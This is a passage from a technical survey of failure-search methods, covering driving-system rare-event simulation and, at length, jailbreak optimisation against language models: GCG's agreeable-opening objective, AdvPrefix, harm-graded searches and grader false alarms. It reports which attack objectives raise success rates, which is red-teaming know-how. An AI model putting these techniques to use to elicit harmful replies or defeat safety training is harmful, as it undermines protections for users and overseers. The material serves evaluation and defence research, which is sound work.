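| Average of all repetitions | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

With horizontal position as the score, almost every repetition missed the upper channel, although about 70% of real crossings use it. A typical estimate was about a third of the true probability. This error was much smaller than in the car example because a fair share of crossings use the lower channel. The average was roughly right only because a few estimates were enormous. In a larger set of six million repetitions, the 1,000 highest estimates contributed about three quarters of the average.

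A third score, distance to the second hollow, is the closest equivalent of miss distance, and it behaved much like horizontal position. A particle starts 1.9 units from the centre of the second hollow, and halfway along the upper channel it is still about 1.84 units away. By this score it has made almost no progress, so the algorithm tends to discard it, even though it has come most of the way as measured by distance from the first hollow. In this example, a score for how far the system had moved from normal conditions worked better than a score for how close it was to the event.

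A second landscape helps separate the effect of having several paths to failure from the effect of failure being rare. Four different scores gave similarly stable estimates when the landscape had one path. When it was changed to have two, the estimated probability stayed about the same, but estimates based on horizontal position became far less stable than those based on the other three scores.

The paper recommends running the method with several different scores and adding repetitions until their confidence intervals overlap. This check is useful, but it can take a lot of computation. At one very low temperature, six million repetitions were not enough. The check can also fail if all the scores miss the same route, as every distance-based score would miss route B.

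The choice of score also affects which failures the tester sees. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), the score most strikingly affected how long the sampled crossings lasted, so an engineer who studied them to learn how the event usually unfolds could get the timing wrong.

### Making failures common and reweighting them

Importance sampling, the other main form of rare-event simulation, changes the probabilities in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a large sensor error normally occurs in one run out of 1,000, and the tester makes it occur in half of them. Each failure with that error then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 1/500 of a failure. If 400 out of 1,000 runs fail with that error, the estimated failure rate is (400/500)/1,000, or 0.08%, rather than 40%.

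Most guided searches don't allow this correction. It works only if the tester knows how likely the search was to try each input, and if every input that can fail had some chance of being tried. An optimiser that simply moves to the input with the lowest predicted score meets neither condition.

Failure rate estimates can also go wrong when a system can fail in several ways. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) warns that importance sampling can do much worse than plain random sampling when a rare event has two or more equally likely ways of happening. If the tester shifts the probabilities towards one of them, the others become rarer in the simulations than in reality. Most estimates then leave them out, and when one turns up, it carries a very large weight.

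*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a complete driving system, including its deep-learning perception and control. It estimated the probability of an accident under a model of standard traffic, so its result, unlike a falsification volume, refers to conditions a car might actually meet. In a motorway scenario, adaptive importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random sampling. The method still needs many simulations, and the estimate is only as accurate as the traffic model.

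### Sampling the range of failures

An engineer can't work out what to fix from a failure rate alone, and a search for the most likely failure returns only one example. Some newer methods try to sample failures in proportion to how often they would occur in use. They train a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to turn random noise step by step into disturbances that make the car being tested fail.

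*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares such a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which Moss and colleagues also tried on the flight planner. It measures density, which is high when the generated failures lie where real failures are concentrated, and coverage, which is the share of real failures with a generated one nearby. In one comparison, the diffusion model had a density of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.90, while the cross-entropy method had 0.67 and 0.48. In a scenario with widely scattered failures, 21% of the diffusion model's samples failed, compared with none of the cross-entropy method's.

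The "real" failures in this comparison came from plain random simulation, so the comparison covers only systems that fail often enough for that method to find failures.

Diffusion models can also be used for ordinary falsification. Khandait et al. (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024*, describe the entrant OD, which starts with 50 random tests and gradually shifts its model's training data towards tests with low robustness. It broke AT6b in all ten runs, after 122.0 simulations on average, about a quarter as many as random search needed in the fixed format. On AT1, where failures are much rarer, it found none. OD stops at its first failure, so the contest does not measure how well its model represents the other failures.

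A method designed to cover every kind of failure can still miss the rare ones when others are much more frequent. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a model that generates perception errors leading to collisions at a four-way intersection. In the first version, the other vehicle could arrive from any of the four directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more common, so they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the other kinds.

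The solution was to train a separate model for each direction. This recovers the missing failures but loses their relative frequency, because each model produces collisions from its own direction however rare they are. To combine the four models' collisions into a realistic sample, a tester would have to weight each model by how often vehicles arrive from its direction and how often those encounters end in a collision, which again requires estimating the failure rate.

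## Jailbreak search guided by the likelihood of an agreeable opening

The ideal score for a jailbreak search would be the probability that the model's reply to a given input is harmful. Estimating it takes many replies and a grader to judge each one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, avoided this by scoring only how the reply begins. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves a harmful request unchanged and searches for text to add that makes the reply more likely to start with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request.

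GCG is now an old method, but its score shaped the jailbreak searches that followed, and researchers have studied its errors closely.

### How the score works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If x is the input and the opening consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

log P(opening | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

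GCG minimises the negative of this sum, called the target loss. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to begin with the opening.

This score has several practical advantages. A model that refuses a thousand times in a row still assigns some small probability to an agreeable opening, and that probability changes with the input, so the search can rank inputs that all end in refusal. The search needs no grader, and the model can compute the whole sum in one pass without writing a reply. The score also has a gradient, which helps identify changes to the input that are worth trying.

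Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target. But a request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may be more likely to give one of the others than the one chosen. A complete answer is also specific to one request, while the same pattern of agreement can be used for any request. The researchers expected that a model that had begun to agree would usually go on to answer.

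They also recognized that if the target were only the word "Sure", the search could find text that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless instead. They restated the request in the target opening to prevent this.

The sum of log-probabilities can mislead even as a measure of agreement. Suppose an opening has five tokens. With one input, the first token has a probability of 0.01 and the other four have 0.95 each, while with another input, all five have 0.4. The sums are −4.8 and −4.6, so the two inputs score almost the same. But a model that always picks its most likely token will never produce the opening for the first input. It could for the second, because 0.4 may be the highest probability at every step.

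### When a better score means less harm

Every reply either begins with the opening or doesn't, so the chance of a harmful reply has two parts:

P(harm) = P(opening) × P(harm | opening) + P(other start) × P(harm | other start)

GCG's score contains only P(opening). Changing the input can change all the other terms too, as in this invented example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the opening | 0.5 | 0.9 |
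| Score (natural log) | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Chance of harm, given the opening | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a harmful reply with the opening | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The score improves while harmful replies that begin with the opening become less common. Replies with other starts cannot make up the difference, because they are now only a tenth of all replies. Even if every one of them were harmful, the total share of harmful replies would be 0.28, which is less than replies with the opening contributed on their own before.

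Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call such an objective inconsistent because improving it does not necessarily make the attack more successful, so even a perfect optimiser could end with an input that fails. In one of their examples, GCG found an input for Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that made the agreeable opening more than 60% likely, but the model continued with a harmless reply that read almost like mockery of the request.

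### Agreement followed by nothing harmful

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by running GCG on four models with 50 harmful requests and labelling 800 replies by hand. A reply counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attempts failed on each model, but for different reasons. Llama-2, released by Meta in 2023, mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but after agreeing it usually gave an incomplete reply or one that didn't answer the request. One example reply restates a request about planting a bomb and then gives advice on sowing seeds.

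When Zhu and colleagues sorted the attempts by final target loss, those with a lower loss had fewer refusals but more empty or off-topic replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. They also made the opening certain by fixing it as the start of the reply. This eliminated direct refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. Poor optimisation therefore can't be the main explanation for the failures, since no search can make the opening more likely than certain.

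One of their experiments on Llama-3 resembles the invented example. When GCG could add only 40 tokens to the request, 62.7% of replies were not refusals, and 16.4% of all replies were harmful. When it could write the whole 40-token input instead, non-refusals rose to 83.8%, but harmful replies fell slightly, to 14.1%. The harmful share of the non-refusals dropped from 26% to 17%. On Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, the same change considerably raised the share of all replies that were harmful, so a better score doesn't always come with a lower share.

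Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found a milder version of the problem on Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals became less common as GCG progressed, but the other replies did not become more likely to be highly harmful. Beyer and colleagues first suspected the fixed opening, because matching it does not favour a harmful answer over a vague one. But they saw a very similar pattern, which they could not explain, when the search used a grader's judgement of the reply, so the opening may not be the only cause.

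The target loss still partly predicts whether an input will succeed. On Vicuna-13B, an older open model, *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) found that inputs with a high loss usually failed, while those with a low loss included both successes and failures. The score can therefore help a search discard unpromising inputs early, but it is a poor way to make the final choice among the promising ones.

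*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) gives an example from a model that refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. In one set of candidate inputs, the only one that succeeded had the third-worst loss. In the most successful type of attack, the share of searches that found a working input at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that returned one as their final result.

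### A loss that never reaches zero

GCG can also search for one piece of text that works on many requests by adding up the target losses for all of them. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, point out that a request's loss usually stays above zero after the attack on it succeeds, so the search keeps working on requests it has already solved.

Raising the opening's probability from 61% to 90% on each of ten solved requests lowers the total loss by about 4. Raising it from 1% to 61% on one unsolved request lowers the loss by about the same amount, but only the second change is likely to produce a new success.

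This method keeps the likelihood of the opening as the basic measurement but combines it differently across requests. To choose between candidate texts, it counts the requests whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to the hardest ones. It also runs several short searches instead of a single long one. Together, these changes raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%. On that model, at least, much of the failure came from how the search used the score rather than from the opening itself.

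### Harmful replies that begin another way

The score also doesn't count harmful replies that begin differently from the target. Llama-3 usually begins a helpful answer with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses on Llama-3 and succeeded more often.

Geisler and colleagues found that some harmful replies opened with a few sentences of refusal and then gave the answer anyway. A search guided by the fixed opening would rank the inputs that produced these replies among its worst.

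Geisler and colleagues replaced the score with an estimate of how harmful the model's replies are, made by grading a handful of them. In one run on Llama 3 8B, the agreeable opening at first became more likely. At step 17, the model's most likely reply turned harmful, and after that the opening became less likely again. Under GCG's own score, those later steps would have counted as lost progress.

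With the search otherwise unchanged, their score raised the success rate on 200 requests from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. The same grader guided the search and judged its success, which may exaggerate the gain.

GCG uses its score both to propose changes to the input and to choose among the proposals. Geisler and colleagues also tested these two uses separately. The old score worked surprisingly well for proposing changes, as long as they used the new score to choose among them. Even random proposals clearly beat ordinary GCG when they chose among them with the new score. The main weakness was therefore in how the old score ranked inputs.

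Beyer and colleagues tried an objective that rewards inputs for making the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, instead of favoring a particular opening. This approach relies on sampling many replies to find a harmful one. The table shows success rates on Llama 3.1 8B after 250 search steps.

| Replies drawn per input | Agreeable opening | Unpredictable first token |
|---|---|---|
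| 1 | 37% | 29% |
| 50 | 79% | 84% |

With one reply, the agreeable opening did better than an objective without any reference to agreement, but with 50 replies the two did about equally well. Some of the harmful replies found with the second objective probably still began with some kind of agreement, but the search did not need to aim for a particular phrase.

### Choosing a better opening

AdvPrefix, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps the idea of a target opening but chooses the opening separately for each model and request. Other language models, with their safety training weakened, write many candidates. Two measurements then decide between them:

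- how often the model goes on to give a complete and relevant harmful answer once its reply has begun with the candidate
- how likely the model already is to begin with the candidate before the search starts

The first measurement estimates P(harm | opening), the term that GCG's score leaves out. The second roughly indicates how easily a search could raise P(opening). The two often conflict, because a longer, more specific opening leads to harmful answers more reliably but is less likely to occur.

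AdvPrefix combines the two measurements as a weighted sum of logarithms. With equal weights, the sum would be the logarithm of P(opening) × P(harm | opening), which is the chance of a harmful reply that begins with the candidate. Zhu and colleagues give P(harm | opening) far more weight. This makes sense because the search can raise the opening's probability later, but its score does nothing to improve what follows the opening.

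The method can also target several openings at once by adding their probabilities, so the search can make progress on whichever is easiest. This again requires a grader, but only while choosing the openings, so the search itself takes as little compute as before.

The table compares GCG using the fixed opening with GCG using a single opening from AdvPrefix. The share of non-refusals that were harmful is calculated from the other two figures.

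| Model | Opening | Refused | Harmful | Harmful share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | fixed | 72.3% | 13.0% | 47% |
| | AdvPrefix | 70.0% | 24.0% | 80% |
| Llama-3 8B | fixed | 45.6% | 12.8% | 24% |
| | AdvPrefix | 23.7% | 54.6% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | fixed | 48.3% | 16.8% | 32% |
| | AdvPrefix | 18.0% | 45.0% | 55% |
| Gemma-2 9B | fixed | 4.0% | 11.2% | 12% |
| | AdvPrefix | 17.0% | 42.0% | 51% |

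On Gemma-2, refusals and harmful replies both became four times as common. A search that selected for fewer refusals would therefore have chosen the fixed opening. On Llama-2, the refusal rate hardly changed, and nearly all of the gain came from what followed the opening. On the other two Llama models, both the refusal rate and what followed the opening improved.

Zhu and colleagues then let GCG add 40 tokens instead of 20, so the search could lower the loss further. With the fixed opening, success doubled on Llama-2 but stayed between 9% and 17% on the three newer models. With AdvPrefix, which aimed the score at the right replies, success rose on all four models, reaching 70% on Llama-3.

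The same grader chose the openings and judged the results, but Zhu and colleagues found similar relative gains with three other graders. A later test was less favourable. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, compared several methods on 100 requests, with success judged by their own scorer:

| Target model | Fixed opening (GCG) | AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|
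| Llama-3 8B | 42% | 25% |
| Vicuna 7B | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 37% |
| Average | 27.5% | 29.0% |

On Llama-3, the ranking is the reverse of the one Zhu and colleagues found. Xiu and colleagues allowed 300 search steps, while the original experiments allowed 1,000. The extra steps may matter because an opening chosen mainly for the text after it may take longer to become likely. Xiu and colleagues were also testing AdvPrefix against their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Neither explanation accounts for GCG's much higher success rate on Llama-3 in Xiu and colleagues' test.

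Such disagreements are common. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88% on requests from the same benchmark. Comparing scores is therefore much more informative when a single team runs the same search with each score.

### Changing only the score

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *ECHO*. Their search repeatedly makes small changes to the wording of a request and keeps the most promising versions. They ran it with four different scores on 100 harmful goals, targeting Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model far behind current ones.

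The first of the four scores was a random number, and the second was the share of the request's main words that appeared in the reply. The third was the average log-probability of the tokens in "Sure, here is". The fourth came from HarmSig, a small language model that rates the harmfulness of the whole reply from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues had trained HarmSig to reproduce the average rating of three larger models.

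The results were scored with StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful and usable a reply is from 0 to 1, and with HarmBench's classifier, which labels whether the model carried out the request.

| Score guiding the search | Mean StrongREJECT rating | HarmBench success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.062 | 1% |
| Keywords in the reply | 0.099 | 2% |
| Likelihood of agreement | 0.253 | 8% |
| Harmfulness of the whole reply | 0.793 | 59% |

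Guiding the search by the likelihood of an agreeable opening worked better than no guidance, but reading the whole reply led to about seven times as many successes (59% compared with 8%). With 100 goals, chance cannot explain a gap that large.

The comparison favours HarmSig in some ways. Before the experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned how often the search makes each kind of change, choosing the settings that gave the highest HarmSig ratings. A simpler version of the search, without this tuning and two other features, still succeeded on 48% of goals when HarmSig guided it. Tuning therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

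The opening they used is also weaker than GCG's original because it does not restate the request. This is close to the case Zou and colleagues warned about, in which the model agrees to something else. An opening that fully restated the request, or one chosen by AdvPrefix, might have done better than 8%.

The test also did not take advantage of how quickly the opening's likelihood can be computed. Scoring with it took about 82 seconds per goal, the same as HarmSig. Random scoring took 74 seconds although it doesn't need a reply, so the program probably generated every reply whichever score it used. A search built around the opening could skip generating replies and try many more inputs in the same time.

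The choice of search also mattered. When Wu and colleagues kept HarmSig but replaced their search with simulated annealing, which sometimes moves to a worse input to explore, success fell to 5%. This was no better than the agreeable opening had done with a suitable search.

HarmSig and both measures of success are trained graders, and they could share the same mistakes. As a check, two people who had not seen the automatic scores judged 200 replies that the full method had obtained from two other models. They counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successes, and HarmBench's classifier counted 71.0%, so most of those successes appear to be real.

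### Tests on newer models

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports GCG attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-4o judged only 4.0% of the model's replies to a standard set of harmful requests to be harmful, and 12.3% of its replies to a set of coding requests. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, the rate for the standard set was 62.6%. Tan and colleagues used a small search budget, which probably lowered the rates on the larger model.

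A low success rate may be due more to the score than to the model. Xiu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with a search that repeatedly picks a new target from the model's own replies, choosing one that is harmful and relevant. The search eventually succeeded on all 100 requests, although GPT-OSS-20B took more rounds on average than any of the other 39 models they tested, which included versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They set no limit on the number of rounds and judged success with their own scorer, so the 100% is not comparable with the 4.0%. They also did not test the fixed opening on these newer models, so they did not measure the score's effect there.

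*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that forcing an agreeable opening still led many recent open models to give harmful replies, though GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted better than earlier models. P(harm | opening) therefore varies between models and has to be measured for each one.

Outsiders usually cannot compute the opening's probability or its gradient for the most capable closed models, so they have to find inputs on an open model and try them on the closed one. Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, using inputs they had found with their whole-reply score. Even with 25 inputs per goal, the attack succeeded on only 10.0% of the goals by HarmBench's measure.

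Researchers still use a fixed opening to compare defences. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used the same agreeable opening against every version of its models, to keep the difficulty equal, and had a grader judge the full replies separately, so that a reply that agreed but didn't comply wouldn't count as a success. But the same opening can be harder to elicit from one version than from another, especially if training has made that opening unlikely.

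Geisler and colleagues found a large error of this kind when they tested a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG with the fixed opening succeeded on 2% of requests, which makes the defence look almost perfect. The same search succeeded on 23% when it was guided by the harmfulness of the replies.

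## Harm graders as the target of a jailbreak search

A search that grades the whole reply no longer counts an agreeable opening as a harmful answer, but it still counts replies that the grader wrongly flags as harmful. Even if the grader rarely makes this error, most of the search's successes can be false, because the search may produce thousands of replies and keep only those the grader flags.

### A grader's two jobs

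Some searches use a grader to rank attempts. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request and a grader rates each reply from 1 to 10. The attacking model receives the ratings and uses them to write requests that might score higher. *Value Probes* (2026) describes a search over whole conversations. In one version, Claude Opus 4.8 scores each branch using a 1-to-10 rubric, and the search continues the most promising branches.

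A grader can also end the search. When it gives a reply a "yes" verdict, or a rating above a threshold, the program counts the reply as a jailbreak and moves on to the next request. Best-of-N jailbreaking uses a grader only in this way. It makes random surface changes to a request and stops at the first reply the grader flags.

*REPRO* (2026) uses one small model, Qwen3-8B, to rank the attempts, decide when to stop the search and measure the reported success rate, which reaches 100%. *REPRO* acknowledges that this is a weakness. If the grader wrongly accepts a reply, the program records the request as solved and never examines it again.

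Ranking attempts by a grader's ratings favors those the grader overrates by chance. Suppose every reply deserves a 3, and the ratings follow a bell curve around 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of 1,000 ratings will be about 7.9 on average. Taking the median of three ratings for each reply, as the search in *Value Probes* does, lowers that to about 6.3, but the median doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes all three times.

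### How a search multiplies false alarms

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a harmful reply that the grader flags, and a probability f of producing a harmless reply that it flags by mistake. The search ends with a false alarm on attempt n if the grader flagged none of the earlier replies and then makes a mistake. The probability of that is

(1 − p − f)ⁿ⁻¹ × f

Adding this up over all values of n gives the share of false alarms among first hits:

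f / (p + f)

The table shows the results for a grader that raises one false alarm per 1,000 attempts (f = 0.001).

| Chance of a real success per attempt (p) | Average attempts to first hit | False alarms among first hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 91% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, so its hits become less reliable only because the model becomes harder to break. On a model that never fails, the chance of at least one false alarm after N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

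For a single request, the share of hits that are false alarms doesn't depend on how many attempts the search may make. Across many requests, that share does depend on the number of attempts, because easy requests produce hits early and hard ones produce them late. Suppose a model fails on 10% of attempts for 50 requests and never fails on another 50, and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. With one attempt per request, the search gets about five hits, and 2% of them are false. With up to 1,000 attempts per request, it gets about 82 hits, and 39% are false. The reported success rate is then 82%, although the model can fail on only half of the requests.

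*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies the same problem in programming, where a model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. More attempts cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong, and problems that need more attempts tend to produce more wrong programs that pass. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even assuming computation was free.

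### What people found when they read the hits

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) provide a rough test of the formula in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, because they read every reply their program reported as a jailbreak. They tried 159 harmful requests on each model, usually with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and used GPT-4o as the grader. The table gives their results for text.

| Model | Success rate | False positive rate |
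|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 52% | 43% |
| Cygnet | 5% | 38% |
| Cygnet with an added system prompt | 67% | 20% |

Cygnet is a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. The added system prompt made it easier to break.

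Hughes and colleagues don't define their false positive rate, which could be a share of the hits (the flagged replies) or of all 159 requests. For Cygnet with the added prompt, a figure caption gives a success rate of 86%, while the text gives 67%. If 86% is the rate before the review, the review removed hits on 19% of all requests, or 22% of the hits. The listed false positive rate of 20% is slightly closer to the share of requests. But the caption and the text both give 5% for plain Cygnet, and a 5% rate before the review could not include false alarms on 38% of requests. The definition therefore remains uncertain, which matters most for plain Cygnet, where either 38% or 88% of the hits were false. For the model with circuit breakers, the share is either 43% or 45%.

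On either reading, there were few false alarms on models that break easily and many on the two heavily defended ones, as the formula predicts. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the jailbreaks came within 100 attempts, so the grader had few chances to make a mistake.

The formula doesn't prove the cause, and differences in p can hardly be the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the model with circuit breakers had almost the same success rate, so real successes were probably about equally hard to find, yet the false positive rate was 5% for Gemini and 43% for the model with circuit breakers. The grader probably made more mistakes per attempt on the model with circuit breakers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this is because the defence trains a model to produce garbled text in response to unsafe requests, which graders may misjudge.

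Hughes and colleagues sorted the false positives into five kinds:

- The model asks what the user wants but gives no harmful content.
- It describes or transcribes the image or recording that contains the request.
- It treats the distorted request as a puzzle and decodes it.
- The reply is too short, or breaks off before it gives any detail.
- The reply is a story with nothing in it that anyone could use.

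The target model decodes requests because the search distorts them, so tests of a grader on ordinary replies alone would rarely include this behavior. The program already ignored flagged replies that were very short, nearly repeated the request or contained phrases typical of decoding. Without these filters, the rates would probably have been higher. The reviewers were also lenient, accepting any reply with relevant information, however incomplete.

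Reviewing the hits afterwards can make the measured success rate too low. The search stops trying a request once the grader flags a hit. If a person later rejects that hit as a false alarm, the request counts as one the model resisted, even though further attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off after many attempts. They suggest resuming the search where it stopped.

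### Replies that comply but don't help

Whether a hit is false also depends on what counts as harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) criticised earlier graders for giving credit to any reply that wasn't an explicit refusal. One earlier paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

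Their grader, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. It rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero. A reply that doesn't refuse but is rated only 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375.

To test the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating for each reply. The replies came from four models and 17 jailbreak methods. The table shows how far some of the graders were from the human ratings on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how well their rankings of the jailbreak methods matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

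| Grader | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's grader | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

Grading replies by checking for refusal phrases tended to rank less useful jailbreak methods above more useful ones. PAIR's grader also scored replies too high, but PAIR was still among the most effective of 37 methods by StrongREJECT's scores. A biased grader can therefore still guide a search to real failures.

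Souly and colleagues also found that many jailbreaks make a model less competent. They applied the 37 methods to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The methods that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's marks on 171 harmless exam questions. A search that rewards only the absence of a refusal may therefore favour inputs that produce useless replies.

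*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss and defined it as the share of a model's usefulness lost after a jailbreak. The tax appears to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. Incompetent replies may therefore cause fewer false alarms on strong models than they did in 2024.

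### How well graders agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies, 730 in all. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless replies in one set and 3.9% in the other. StrongREJECT's rubric came second. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but about 35% of the replies it flagged were harmless. JADES's creators also built the first set, but JADES did best on the second set too.

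Error rates like these can't be used as f in the formula. Mu's second set contained no refusals, but most attempts in a hard search end in a plain refusal, which a good grader easily recognises. If f were 3.9%, about 98% of searches on an unbreakable model would end in a reported success within 100 attempts, and the low rates Hughes and colleagues found on most models would be impossible.

Graders also react to style. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies in different styles, which hardly changed people's verdicts. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. Llama Guard, another grader, instead flagged more of the harmless replies in the story style, 18% compared with 12% of the originals. WildGuard, the most accurate grader on the originals, missed every harmful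 reply when the researchers added harmless text before and after it. A search guided by such a grader could discard inputs that work and keep others because of the style of the replies they produce.

Some graders make nearly all their mistakes in one direction. For *SARSteer* (2025), people checked a grader's verdicts on 500 replies from models that take audio input. The grader had called 43 harmless replies unsafe and missed only three harmful ones. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports the opposite problem in small graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which can understate jailbreak success more than twentyfold. These graders can still pass a test of overall agreement if most of the replies tested are refusals.

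Error rates also differ between the models under test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate for a single attempt per request as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In their example, two models both truly fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for a harmful reply, a mistake that was rare with other models.

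### When the search selects for mistakes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined the replies that matter most here, those a grader had already flagged during attacks. The attacks included Best-of-N, PAIR and two versions of GCG, and the targets were four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The small trained version of StrongREJECT picked out the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of them. They judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its statement that the lowest harm ratings were the most common agrees with the counts.)

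The same grader had almost no bias in the test by Souly and colleagues. Both results can be right, because when real successes are scarce, a grader that does well on a mixed sample can still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. The 78% doesn't contradict the low rates in the Best-of-N review either, because that review used another grader, extra filters and a different mix of models. The labelled set covers several attacks and models and often includes many replies to the same request, so the 78% isn't the error rate of any particular search.

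False alarms can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged replies has more chances of including a real success.

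Best-of-N changes its inputs at random, so it picks up a grader's mistakes by chance. A search that follows the grader's score might learn to produce those mistakes, and f would then rise during the search. An attacker trained on the score could settle on one way of causing a mistake and repeat it.

The evidence that attacks learn to fool the graders in jailbreak searches is mixed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human harm ratings stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. If the attacks were learning to fool the graders, the graders' scores would have risen consistently, but they did not. The sample contained only flagged replies, which may hide a trend.

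One result does fit the idea. A grader called JailJudge was worse at separating harmful from harmless replies by Llama 3.1 8B when the replies were found with the version of GCG that uses a grader's feedback. It scored 0.48 on those replies and 0.64 on replies found with ordinary GCG, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence because it comes from one grader and one model.

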